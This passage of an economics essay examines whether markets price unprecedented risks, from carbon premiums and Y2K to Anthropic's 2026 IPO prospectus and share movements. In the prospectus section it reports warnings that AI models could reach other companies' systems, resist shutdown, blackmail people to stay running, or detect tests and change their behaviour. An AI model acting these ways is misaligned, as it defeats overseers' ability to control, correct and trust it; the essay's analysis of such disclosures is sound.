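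To avoid this, Crosignani and colleagues compared each year's returns with the previous year's emissions intensity. They found a premium, including in data from companies that reported their own emissions. The premium came mainly from the years after the 2015 Paris climate agreement and was weaker for large companies.

The size of the premium that Crosignani and colleagues found depended heavily on whether they included a few "super emitters", mostly electricity generators. Among these companies, the dirtier ones earned less. The researchers have reasons to treat them separately, including evidence that emissions intensity is a poor measure of how green a power company is. Still, a carbon tax would presumably hit power companies hard, so a premium that shows up most clearly when they are excluded is weak evidence that investors have priced in the risk of such a tax.

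The premium may reflect some investors' dislike of pollution rather than risk. If these investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, the share prices fall and the returns rise for those who do hold them. In that case, the premium would contain no information about the probability of a carbon tax.

According to *Beyond Brown Oil Shocks and Carbon Premium* (2026), a higher oil price is a windfall for oil producers but affects other high-emission companies only indirectly, so a researcher who groups them together can mistake oil news for climate news. *The Network Origins of the Carbon Risk Premium* points out that a low-emission company can be highly exposed, in ways its emissions figures don't reveal, if its customers would cut their orders when climate policy tightens.

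The European Union has capped emissions and let companies trade allowances for about two decades, so European companies already pay a visible price for carbon. Yet *The Price of Emissions* (2026) calls it an open question whether financial markets price exposure to the scheme as a risk. If economists can't agree on whether markets price a cost that companies pay every year, they are unlikely to find the price of catastrophe risk in the same kind of data.

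### The cost of insurance against a crash

Options can give more direct evidence about losses that have not happened. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price for a limited time. If a share trades at $100, a one-month option to sell it at $80 pays off only if the price falls below $80, so buying one is like buying insurance against a crash.

In *Carbon Tail Risk*, Ilhan, Sautner and Vilkov (2021) studied options on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They converted each option's price into an implied volatility, which is how much the share price would have to swing for the option to be worth its price. They then measured how steeply implied volatility rises for options that pay only after larger falls in the share price. A steeper slope means investors are paying relatively more for protection against a crash.

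The slope was steeper for companies in industries with high emissions relative to their market value, as Ilhan and colleagues explain in a summary of the paper. A one-standard-deviation increase in carbon intensity went with a 0.014 increase in the slope, or 10% of the slope's standard deviation. This modest effect was larger when there was more negative news about climate change.

The 2016 US presidential election provides a cleaner test, because Hillary Clinton had promised to tighten climate policy, Donald Trump had said he wouldn't, and the result surprised investors. After Trump won, the slope for highly carbon-intense companies fell by 0.025 relative to others, about 12% of its standard deviation. Protection became cheaper, as it should have if its price had included the risk of strict climate policy.

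This is some of the best evidence that markets can price a danger with no loss record, since no large economy had been through the kind of abrupt transition that investors feared. As supporters of market pricing expect, emissions reports helped identify the exposed industries, and political news helped investors judge the odds of such a transition.

But the result doesn't show that investors judged the odds correctly. Suppose the option to sell at $80 costs 20 cents and would pay $20 in a crash that took the share to $60. If the seller charges only the expected loss, the implied chance of a crash is 1%. If the seller charges twice the expected loss because the odds are unclear, the implied chance is 0.5%. The two cases look identical in the data. Ilhan and colleagues also used options with only 30 days left, so the prices reflect fears about the coming month more than about 2050.

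### Physical risk

Economists have found less evidence that share prices reflect future changes in climate. In *Physical Risk and Equity Prices* (2020), Deghi, Feng and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared 68 national stock markets. They checked whether the ratio of share prices to earnings in 2019 was lower in countries facing larger increases in heat, drought, heavy rain or sea level. They allowed for differences in interest rates and in how fast and how steadily earnings grew.

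Stock markets in countries more threatened by climate change showed no sign of a discount in any of four emissions scenarios. On five of six measures of danger, these markets were valued slightly higher than others. The result didn't change after accounting for how well each country could adapt. In more than half of the 27 countries covered by a separate test, shares that were especially sensitive to unusual temperatures did worse than standard models predict, which suggests that investors had overlooked the weather.

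Deghi and colleagues conclude that investors may be paying too little attention to climate risk, and recommend mandatory disclosure. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even well-informed investors might have lowered share prices only slightly. They cite estimates that unchecked warming would reduce world output by less than 5% in 2050 and less than 10% in 2100. If company payouts fell by the full 5% from 2050 and 10% from 2100, the value of a share in 2020 would be about 1.3% lower at a 5% return, or 2.6% lower if payouts would otherwise have grown by 2% a year. Price-to-earnings ratios differ between countries by far more than that for other reasons, so a comparison of 68 countries could easily miss a discount that small.

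(This calculation uses average losses. The most exposed countries would lose more, and the estimates may miss tipping points.)

Past disasters also had small effects on share prices on average. Around large disasters, national stock markets fell by about 1% more than expected from world market movements. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest disaster in the sample, caused no visible drop in the US index. But the average was a poor guide to Thailand, where the market fell by about 30% within 40 trading days after floods in 2011 that cost the country about 10% of its yearly output.

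Bond investors seem more attentive. US counties that face rising seas pay more for long-term borrowing, according to a study cited by Deghi and colleagues, who found a similar pattern for some national governments. This may be partly because a county's location is obvious, while a listed company may have factories, suppliers and customers in dozens of countries. If so, Armour and colleagues are right that companies should disclose where their assets are.

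### After Britain made companies report

In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies incorporated there to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Companies elsewhere in Europe didn't face this rule, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after. If British companies cut emissions by 12% and the others by 4%, for example, researchers would attribute the 8-percentage-point difference to the rule.

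Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, found that British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the comparison companies, with no significant change in gross margins. Their 2019 draft, *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?*, had put the reduction at about 18%, and their 2020 draft at 14% to 18%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated it at about 16%. Both studies found that emissions fell, but the reduction could be 8% or twice that.

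Some of the reduction may also reflect emissions that moved to other companies, since a company can lower its own emissions by buying parts it used to make. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a finding that companies' scope 3 emissions average 11.4 times their scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. For a company with that ratio, a 0.7% increase in scope 3 emissions would cancel out an 8% cut in scope 1 and 2 emissions.

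In another version of their paper, Jouvenot and Krueger also report that companies that disclosed low emissions relative to others in their industry had higher share returns than standard models predict, and companies that disclosed high emissions had lower returns. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly testing mandatory disclosure. The result suggests that investors learned something from the reports and used it to rank companies, as supporters of market pricing predict.

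Jouvenot and Krueger attribute the fall in emissions to a mix of pressure from institutional investors, competitors and other stakeholders. Some of that pressure could have worked without any change in the share price, so the fall doesn't show that the higher cost of capital caused companies to cut emissions. People who want disclosure mainly for governments and the public can therefore also claim Britain's rule as a success.

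Investors seem to want the information. Ilhan, Krueger, Sautner and Starks surveyed institutional investors for *Climate Risk Disclosure and Institutional Investors* (2023) and found strong demand for climate disclosure. They also found that companies owned by climate-conscious institutions disclosed more. To test whether investors' demand led to the additional disclosure, they used a French law that required institutional investors to report on climate.

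In *Climate finance and disclosure for institutional investors* (2020), Ameli and colleagues conclude from a survey of institutional investors that disclosure can correct some biases and improve some prices, but can't on its own redirect money on the scale the transition needs. They argue that transparency is not enough because institutional investors don't behave as the theory of efficient markets assumes.

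Chenet and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 investors by the bank HSBC in which only 10% considered climate disclosures a relevant source of information. They also report that, after work on the TCFD began in 2015, the largest investment banks provided more than $1.9 trillion to the fossil fuel companies expanding most aggressively. This figure is disappointing for anyone who hoped disclosure would redirect finance, but it is weak evidence about pricing, because a bank that prices the risk correctly may still lend to an oil company at a higher interest rate.

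### A price can move without becoming right

The researchers in these studies can't compare the price with the correct one, because they don't know the true probability of the loss. The cement maker in the earlier example would lose $50 million a year to a carbon tax. If the tax lasted forever, the loss would be worth $1 billion today at a 5% return. Suppose the company is otherwise worth $5 billion, and its value falls by $100 million on the day it first reports its emissions. That fall would be correct if the chance of the tax were 10%. If the chance were 60%, the value should have fallen by $600 million, and if it were 2%, by only $20 million. An economist who finds that this 2% fall in value is statistically significant still can't tell which probability is correct.

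Comparisons between companies are easier to check because, as with the two cement makers, they don't depend on how likely the tax is. Jouvenot and Krueger's results suggest that investors at least ranked the companies correctly, but can't show that they got the amounts right.

Economists who study returns have a similar problem, because the feared loss hasn't happened in their data. The buyer who pays $165 for a share with a 1% yearly chance of ruin earns an extra 1.1 percentage points a year as long as the company survives. This extra return only makes up for a loss that hasn't happened yet, though in the data it looks like a reward for holding the share. The data would look the same if the true chance of ruin were 0.1% and the buyer had got a bargain.

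Establishing that there is an extra return can also take decades. Companies with high emissions tend to rise and fall together, so adding more of them to the sample doesn't remove all the noise. If the gap between their returns and those of other companies varies by 5 percentage points from year to year, researchers would need about 80 years of data to be reasonably sure that a premium of 1.1 points was above zero.

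Most of this evidence is also about emissions, which companies can measure and investors can multiply by an existing carbon price to get a cost. There is much less evidence about unprecedented losses. The option prices reflect fears of a future policy, and the IMF's comparison is about future weather, but neither study tests a price against what eventually happened. That test requires a risk whose outcome will be known by a fixed date.

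### The Year 2000 problem

In the 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits, and nobody knew how many would fail when 99 became 00. Programmers had seen individual date errors, but the economy had never faced so many on the same day. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

In the summer of 1998, the SEC issued guidance on how companies should report the Year 2000 computer problem under existing disclosure rules. A company for which the problem was material had to describe how ready its systems were, what repairs would cost, what risks it faced, including its "most reasonably likely worst case scenario", and what it would do if the repairs failed. The SEC didn't ask for a probability. In October 1998, Congress passed a law that limited companies' liability for statements about their readiness, an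 early version of the safe harbor that some people now want for AI.

Only minor failures occurred on January 1, 2000, which could mean that the fear had been excessive or that the repairs had worked. The outcome also isn't enough to determine which investors had estimated the probability of widespread failure correctly, because minor failures were likely whether that probability was 0.1% or 10%.

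Even so, the case allows a test that climate change doesn't. If investors had marked down unprepared companies, those shares should have recovered once the date had passed. The size of the recovery would show how large a discount investors had applied, though not how large it should have been. But the recovery would have been hard to detect, because a company with a 5% chance of losing a fifth of its value should have sold at a 1% discount, and many shares move that much on an ordinary day.

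Mark Anderson, Rajiv Banker and Sury Ravindran studied companies' reported spending on the Y2K problem in *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* (2006). They found that large US companies that spent more were generally worth more. Investors apparently saw the spending as an investment in better computers, so they did learn something from the disclosures. But that finding is about the value of new technology, and gives little evidence of whether investors had priced in a breakdown.

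The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also sold securities dealers options to borrow from it at a fixed rate, which insured them against a shortage of cash around January 1, 2000. In *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Markets* (2009), Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang used the prices of these options to measure the dealers' fears, and concluded that the program had eased them. The dealers were therefore able to price a risk from an unprecedented event, but that risk was a shortage of cash, which central banks understand well. They were reassured by the Federal Reserve's willingness to lend rather than by company disclosures.

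### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The consulting firm Great Circle tried to draw lessons for AI from the history of the TCFD in a March 2026 white paper, *From Carbon to Code*. It interviewed dozens of people who had built the TCFD and other climate finance initiatives. The firm's founder, Dan Firger, summarizes the results in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*. He credits the TCFD's success to its backing by financial regulators, a simple message that climate was a business issue, and a decade in which companies could phase it in. He thinks climate finance went wrong when it drifted into wider social and political goals and produced too many overlapping schemes. (Great Circle wrote the paper in partnership with the Omidyar Network, which has invested in Anthropic.)

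These lessons are about getting investors and companies to adopt a reporting system. A system can be widely adopted without making prices more accurate, as the disputes over the carbon premium show. Firger also advises working through financial regulators and limiting disclosure to what is financially material, but this would leave out much of the harm an AI disaster could do to other people.

Disclosure for AI can't be phased in over a decade. A company's emissions intensity changes little from year to year, so last year's report is a good guide to this year's exposure. But AI developers release new models every few months, and a safety test of the old model may provide little information about the new one. Investors were also slow to respond to climate risk, if Crosignani and colleagues are right that the premium for it dates mainly from after 2015, when governments had already been negotiating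 about the climate for more than twenty years.

The small number of frontier developers makes it much harder to measure whether disclosure works. Suppose a new disclosure rule lowers share prices by 2% on the day companies first report, and that each share normally moves by about 2.5% a day for unrelated reasons. With 1,000 companies, researchers could measure the average effect to within a fraction of a percentage point. With five, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way, so they couldn't be sure the rule had any effect. The developers' share prices also tend to react to the same news, which would make the estimate even less precise.

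Researchers could include the thousands of companies that use AI, but they mostly face different risks, such as outages and lawsuits. Most investors don't feel ready to judge even these. RFK Human Rights' *Responsible Data and AI Investment in Private Markets LP Summit A Summary* cites a survey in which 75% of investors in private funds considered AI a material risk to their investments, but only 19% felt properly equipped to manage it.

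In one respect, the climate studies may understate what disclosure could do for AI, because outsiders already know a good deal about climate risk. They have public climate science and satellite images, and a vendor can roughly estimate a company's emissions from its size and industry. A report that confirms what investors had guessed won't move the price much. Nobody can use an AI developer's sales to estimate how often its safeguards fail, so investors could learn far more from a report on those failures.

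Investors would still have trouble using what AI developers disclose. Firger notes that AI has no accepted single measure that investors can compare across companies, as they can with greenhouse gas emissions. A carbon tax also turns tons of emissions directly into dollars. If a developer reports that its safeguards failed in 3% of tests, investors have no similar way to work out what that will cost.

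## What AI companies disclose, and how investors priced Anthropic

A 3% failure rate would still be far more specific than most of what companies publish about AI. Their annual reports mention AI risk much more often than they used to, but usually in terms that could apply to almost any business. In November 2026, investors had to value a frontier AI developer that had warned them of a possible catastrophe.

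### More warnings, few details

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 US-listed companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Most of the increase came after 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

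These figures count mentions, and a mention can be a single sentence. In 2024, companies averaged 2.7 sentences on AI risk. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description. Some may have good reason to fear hackers or competitors who use AI, but others probably added a warning because other companies had.

The researchers also read what 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms, wrote about AI in their filings. The companies wrote mostly about legal trouble and competition, often in generic terms and without explaining how they were managing the risks. Almost any company can truthfully warn that new AI laws might raise its costs, so that warning doesn't help investors decide which shares are worth less.

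*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead checked company documents against a list of 24 specific AI risks. The study covered 539 annual reports and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

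Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged that their systems might discriminate against people, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Almost no company of any kind mentioned dangerous capabilities, or the possibility that developers will neglect safety in a race with one another. (OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when the researchers chose their sample, so the figures leave out two of the developers that talk about such dangers most.)

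The researchers had no base rates for judging these omissions, so they used a survey of 272 AI experts. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions, and a company that finds them implausible has no duty to repeat them. Still, companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts held businesses like theirs most responsible for addressing it. One would expect them to be more likely to do so if they decided what to report by carefully examining their own role.

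An AI failure that has already happened should appear on Form 8-K instead. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned business matters such as licensing deals, contracts for computing power and financial results. A count of filings can't show whether companies kept quiet about their AI failures or had few that were large enough to matter to investors.

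Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies disclose too little, and they cite the class actions that shareholders brought over misleading statements about AI, which numbered 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. These lawsuits are weak evidence of hidden dangers, because shareholders can also sue a company for exaggerating how good its AI is. A better argument is that investors can't price risks that nobody has told them about, so a high share price doesn't show that a company has disclosed enough.

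### Risk reports by developers

Frontier developers publish more about their models outside their securities filings than in them. Under its own safety policy, Anthropic issues risk reports that contain the kind of assessment SB 53 requires large developers to summarize. In an April 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks in a model with Mythos Preview's capabilities, but said the same standard of work would not be good enough for much more capable models.

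An investor learns from this that the risk is rising but not how large it is, and the verbal ratings allowed by the EU Code have the same limitation. "Very low" could describe a 1-in-1,000 chance of total loss or a 1-in-100,000 chance. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, the expected loss is $1.3 billion in the first case and $13 million in the second.

Anthropic had its own Claude model review part of a later report, from August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review was favorable overall but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely blacked out one of the incidents most informative about whether its models were aligned. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair.

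A company's own product is hardly an independent reviewer, though this review was less flattering than one might expect. The blacked-out incident may be just what an insurer would need to estimate how close a near miss came to disaster. The review also revealed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed over whether to raise the risk level. A cautious investor would want to know that the final rating was in doubt, but could not have learned this from the rating alone.

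### The prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026. It had 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 for SpaceX, a rival AI developer that listed in June, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic warned that its models could gain access to other companies' systems, "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation.

A draft that reporters had described in late September contained another warning. Anthropic said that a model might realize it was being tested and change its behavior, which would make it hard to determine whether the model was safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. That possibility makes many of Anthropic's other disclosures less useful. If a model passes 1,000 safety tests but may have recognized most of them as tests, the results are weak evidence of how it will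 behave for a customer.

According to CBS News, Anthropic also warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors valuing the company therefore had to account for a risk that Anthropic thought insurers might be unable to price.

Much of the prospectus describes catastrophe as a business problem, as one would expect under Item 105. For example, Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke "sweeping regulatory responses". This warning is useful because an investor might otherwise assume that only Anthropic's own safeguards mattered. It would be more useful if Anthropic had also said how much a ban on its largest models would cost.

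Journalists quoted the warnings at length, in articles such as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). None of the quoted warnings includes a probability, a range of losses, or an explanation of how a particular disaster would affect revenue.

In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a public event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The company's lawyers might not want that figure in a prospectus, because US law gives listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts but doesn't extend it to initial public offerings.

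The 25% is consistent with the "very low" in the April report, because Amodei was talking about AI in general over an unspecified period, while the report was about particular models at the time. An investor needs to know how likely it is that a disaster makes Anthropic's shares worthless, and by when, but neither estimate provides this.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus for his newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The best-known sentence does use the passive. It says that advanced AI could threaten humanity if systems were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with a lot of autonomy, but doesn't say who would allow it. Mowshowitz also reads the company's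 core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. An investor who put the two passages together would conclude that Anthropic itself intends to give AI systems some of that autonomy.

His criticism applies partly to the type of document, since a list that runs from staff turnover to human extinction makes every risk on it sound routine. But Anthropic chose how much space to give each risk. A reader can't tell from the 93 pages whether the company considers extinction more or less likely than losing a big customer.

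### What investors paid

On November 18, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, according to CNA's *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at $83 a share, source says*. On their first day, the shares opened at $111.50, traded between $92.72 and $115.10, and closed at $97.17, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each fell more than 2%.

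The share price doesn't show whether investors ignored the warnings, or read them in full, subtracted a sensible amount for the danger and still thought the company worth more than $83 a share. The table shows why. It assumes a share that would be worth $83 if there were no danger, and a disaster that can happen only once and would make the share worthless.

| Danger or price movement | Dollars per share |
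|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of total loss | 0.08 |
| 1% chance of total loss | 0.83 |
| 10% chance of total loss | 8.30 |
| 25% chance of total loss | 20.75 |
| First day's rise, from offer price to close | 14.17 |
| First day's range, from lowest to highest price | 22.38 |

The first day's rise in the share price was 17 times the discount for a 1% chance of total loss. Even if investors had treated Amodei's 25% chance of a bad outcome for the world as a 25% chance that the shares would become worthless, the discount would have been smaller than the gap between that day's highest and lowest prices.

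The rise itself isn't unusual. Since 1980, newly listed US shares have gained an average of nearly a fifth on their first day, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. This is partly because banks tend to set offer prices low.

A danger that recurs every year would lower the price much more than a one-off chance, but it would be just as hard to detect. If the earlier share's $10 annual payment grew by 3% a year, then at a 5% return the share would be worth $500 without any danger and about $327 with a 1% yearly chance of ruin. With no danger but only 2% growth, it would be worth about $333. An economist who saw a price of $330 couldn't tell whether investors feared a disaster or expected slightly slower growth.

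Investors' estimates of Anthropic's growth differ by far more than one percentage point. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and nobody knows how long such growth can last. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances, then to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. By comparison, a 1% chance of losing $2 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion.

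### Why there was nothing to compare

Economists usually measure the effect of news by comparing a company's share price just before and just after it. Anthropic's shares weren't trading when it published the prospectus, so there was no earlier price to use. Prediction markets were one of the rougher substitutes. According to Mowshowitz, they implied that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue.

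Economists couldn't have learned much from a similar figure for the day of the filing, because investors had known about the warnings for a month. Efficient prices don't move when a company repeats public information, but prices also don't move if investors ignore such warnings. The press had already reported on the draft when buyers talked of $2 trillion in early October, so those buyers had either allowed for the danger or decided to disregard it.

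There was also no similar company without the warnings to compare with Anthropic. The closest is SpaceX, whose value rose by about 19% on its first day, from $1.77 trillion to $2.1 trillion. SpaceX did slightly better than Anthropic and had 38 pages of risk factors to Anthropic's 93, but its rocket and internet businesses could also explain the difference. OpenAI would be a much better comparison, and could list as early as 2027. Even then, an accident at either company would hurt both, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. If an accident at OpenAI lowered both share prices by 5%, comparing the two companies would not reveal that investors had responded to the danger.

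Some investors would buy the shares whatever the prospectus disclosed. Index funds have to hold the companies in their index, and *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Most of the company's other shares were not yet for sale. When few shares are available to borrow, investors who think the price is too high can't easily bet against it, so the price depends more on optimists.

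### Two weeks of trading

The shares then moved a lot without any new information about catastrophe. They fell by over 10% on the second day, during a wider sell-off of AI companies (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). On November 24, they fell 6.6% and closed below the offer price for the first time, while the Nasdaq fell only 1.4% (finanzen.at, 2026, *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again*). Investors had learned the evening before that Amodei had sold shares worth more than $280 million. Some may have taken this as a bad sign, but others were selling AI shares in general.

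On November 30, Anthropic said it would pause the main stage of training for its next model until at least January. Amodei called the pause a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The shares rose about 16% that day to $106.45, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor website.

If the whole rise came from a lower chance of disaster, investors must have decided that a one-off risk of about 14% had disappeared overnight. A pause of a few weeks can't plausibly remove that much risk. It could even have made investors more worried, since a company that stops training may have found something alarming. Investors may also have expected regulators to treat a company favorably for slowing down voluntarily. On the same day, MSCI added Anthropic to one of its main share indexes, so index funds had to buy the shares. The article sensibly concludes that nobody can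 tell from outside which of these mattered most.

By December 3, the shares had reached a record close of $121.04. They slipped overnight after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling almost 20% short of its revenue target, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), from the same website. The news was bad for a competitor but also raised doubts about whether AI would earn back what companies had spent on it. If investors have trouble telling whether a rival's revenue shortfall helps or hurts Anthropic, they will find a report of a near miss in Anthropic's laboratory at least as hard to interpret.

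The offering also shows how little a discount for risk would cost Anthropic. The company sold $79.4 billion of new shares to the public, and would have raised about $800 million less if a disclosure had convinced investors that there was an additional 1% chance of total loss. It already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the offering, so it could still have afforded nearly any project. The higher cost of capital, which is supposed to make companies behave more carefully, would therefore have given Anthropic little reason to change its plans.

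### Looking for catastrophe in interest rates

Comparing Anthropic with other investments can't reveal whether investors fear extinction. Mowshowitz notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds "perform identically", and the same is true of shares in an unrelated company, such as a bakery. Fear of extinction therefore gives investors no reason to prefer the bakery to Anthropic, whereas fear of a ban on large AI models should lower Anthropic's share price relative to the bakery's.

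They do have a reason to save less, and economists have looked for signs of this in interest rates. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to transform the world. People who think they may not live to spend their savings would rather spend now. So would people who expect AI to make them much richer, because they won't need the savings. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher rate to persuade anyone to lend. In a simple version of the model:

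real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + growth

If impatience accounts for 1% and people expect their consumption to grow by 1.5% a year, the rate is 2.5%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 3.5%. If AI instead led to growth of 30% a year, the rate would be above 30%.

Chow and colleagues found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. That supports the part of the theory about wealth, but the part about extinction is harder to test because extinction has never happened. In a January 2023 essay, they concluded from the low rates at the time that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within the next 30 years.

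This method doesn't depend on any one company's prospects, and it captures harm to everybody, at least to the extent that savers worry about their own deaths. But investors can't tell from a rise in rates which future to prepare for. In the example, growth of 2.5% with no danger would give the same 3.5% rate as a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Rates also rise for other reasons, such as government deficits or heavy borrowing by AI companies to build data centers.

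Low interest rates also don't prove that the danger is small, because investors who see it coming have trouble profiting from it. Suppose a trader is sure that the rate should be 3.5% instead of 2.5%. If other investors come to agree, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years will lose about a quarter of its value, and she can make money by selling it short. But if they never agree, she loses money on the trade until the disaster, and afterwards she can't collect. She could borrow and spend the money now, but few people can borrow enough to affect interest rates.

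In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied changes in US bond yields, rather than their level, around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the new models had made investors more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of a boom.

Under a standard model of saving, this means that investors had come to expect slower growth, or to think extinction or extraordinary wealth less likely. Perhaps some of the models were less impressive than investors had expected. But there were only a limited number of major releases in the two years, and plenty of other news affected bonds in the weeks after each one. The result also concerns product releases, which developers promote, rather than reports of the products' risks.

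Economists could repeat the exercise with safety disclosures, but the effects would probably be too small to detect. Suppose a developer published a test result alarming enough to double investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, from 0.01% to 0.02%. In the simple model, that would raise the interest rate by 0.01 percentage points, and long-term yields often move five times that much in a day.

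## Whether prices would include harm to other people

Even if investors knew the exact chance of a disaster and every share price reflected it, those prices could still leave out most of the harm, because shareholders would bear only part of it.

### What shareholders can lose

Suppose a company is worth $1.3 trillion, roughly what buyers thought Anthropic was worth shortly before its shares began trading. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance of an event that destroys the company and does $5 trillion of harm to other people. The expected loss is $13 billion a year for shareholders and $50 billion a year for everyone else. Even if investors were fully informed, the share price would reflect only the $13 billion.

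Suppose a safeguard costing $20 billion a year would remove the danger. For society, it would be well worth the money, since it would prevent $63 billion of expected losses. But shareholders would be spending $20 billion to save $13 billion, so a company run purely for their benefit wouldn't buy it. Disclosure could make investors more certain of the $13 billion without giving them any reason to count the $50 billion of harm to other people.

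Lawsuits wouldn't close this gap. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If the victims sued for $5 trillion, they would collect whatever was left of a ruined company, and shareholders would lose the same $1.3 trillion as without the lawsuit. Shareholders would also gain nothing if the company halved the harm. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for the damage it does.

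Liability matters more when the company would survive the accident. If there is a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm to others but leaves the company intact, shareholders expect to lose $1 billion a year if the company has to pay, and nothing if it doesn't. Disclosure therefore affects prices more where the law makes companies pay for the harm they disclose.

California has mostly chosen disclosure without liability. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some AI companies liable for harm from their models. In an interview quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and SB 53, called the first "more of a liability-focused bill" and the second "more focused on transparency". Victims can still sue under ordinary law. SB 53 gives investors more information about dangers to the public but little additional reason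 to care about them.

The share price may indirectly reflect some of the missing $50 billion, since investors pay less for a share if the disaster would also hurt their other investments. But most of the harm from a disaster that killed many people wouldn't lower the value of anyone's investments.

Extinction is the extreme case. A contract that paid $1 billion if humanity died out would be worthless to a buyer, because nobody would be left to collect, and a seller could give it away without risk. Its price would be about zero whether the chance of extinction were 0.01% or 10%. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about lawsuits, and adds that a company whose AI killed a million people would go bankrupt and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a million deaths would come to about $10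 trillion, twice the harm in the example above.

### Borrowing from nuclear power

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. Reactors had never melted down near a city, private insurers wouldn't cover them, and companies didn't want to build them without insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues describe the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry.

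Today each US nuclear plant has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, which adds over $10 billion. European countries have a smaller version under the Paris Convention. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

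Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for frontier AI developers. It would apply to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one, and the developer's liability would have three features:

- **Strict.** Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- **Exclusive.** Only the developer would be liable, even if another company had built the product that did the harm.
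- **Limited.** The law would cap what the developer owes. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would simply lead them to do less.

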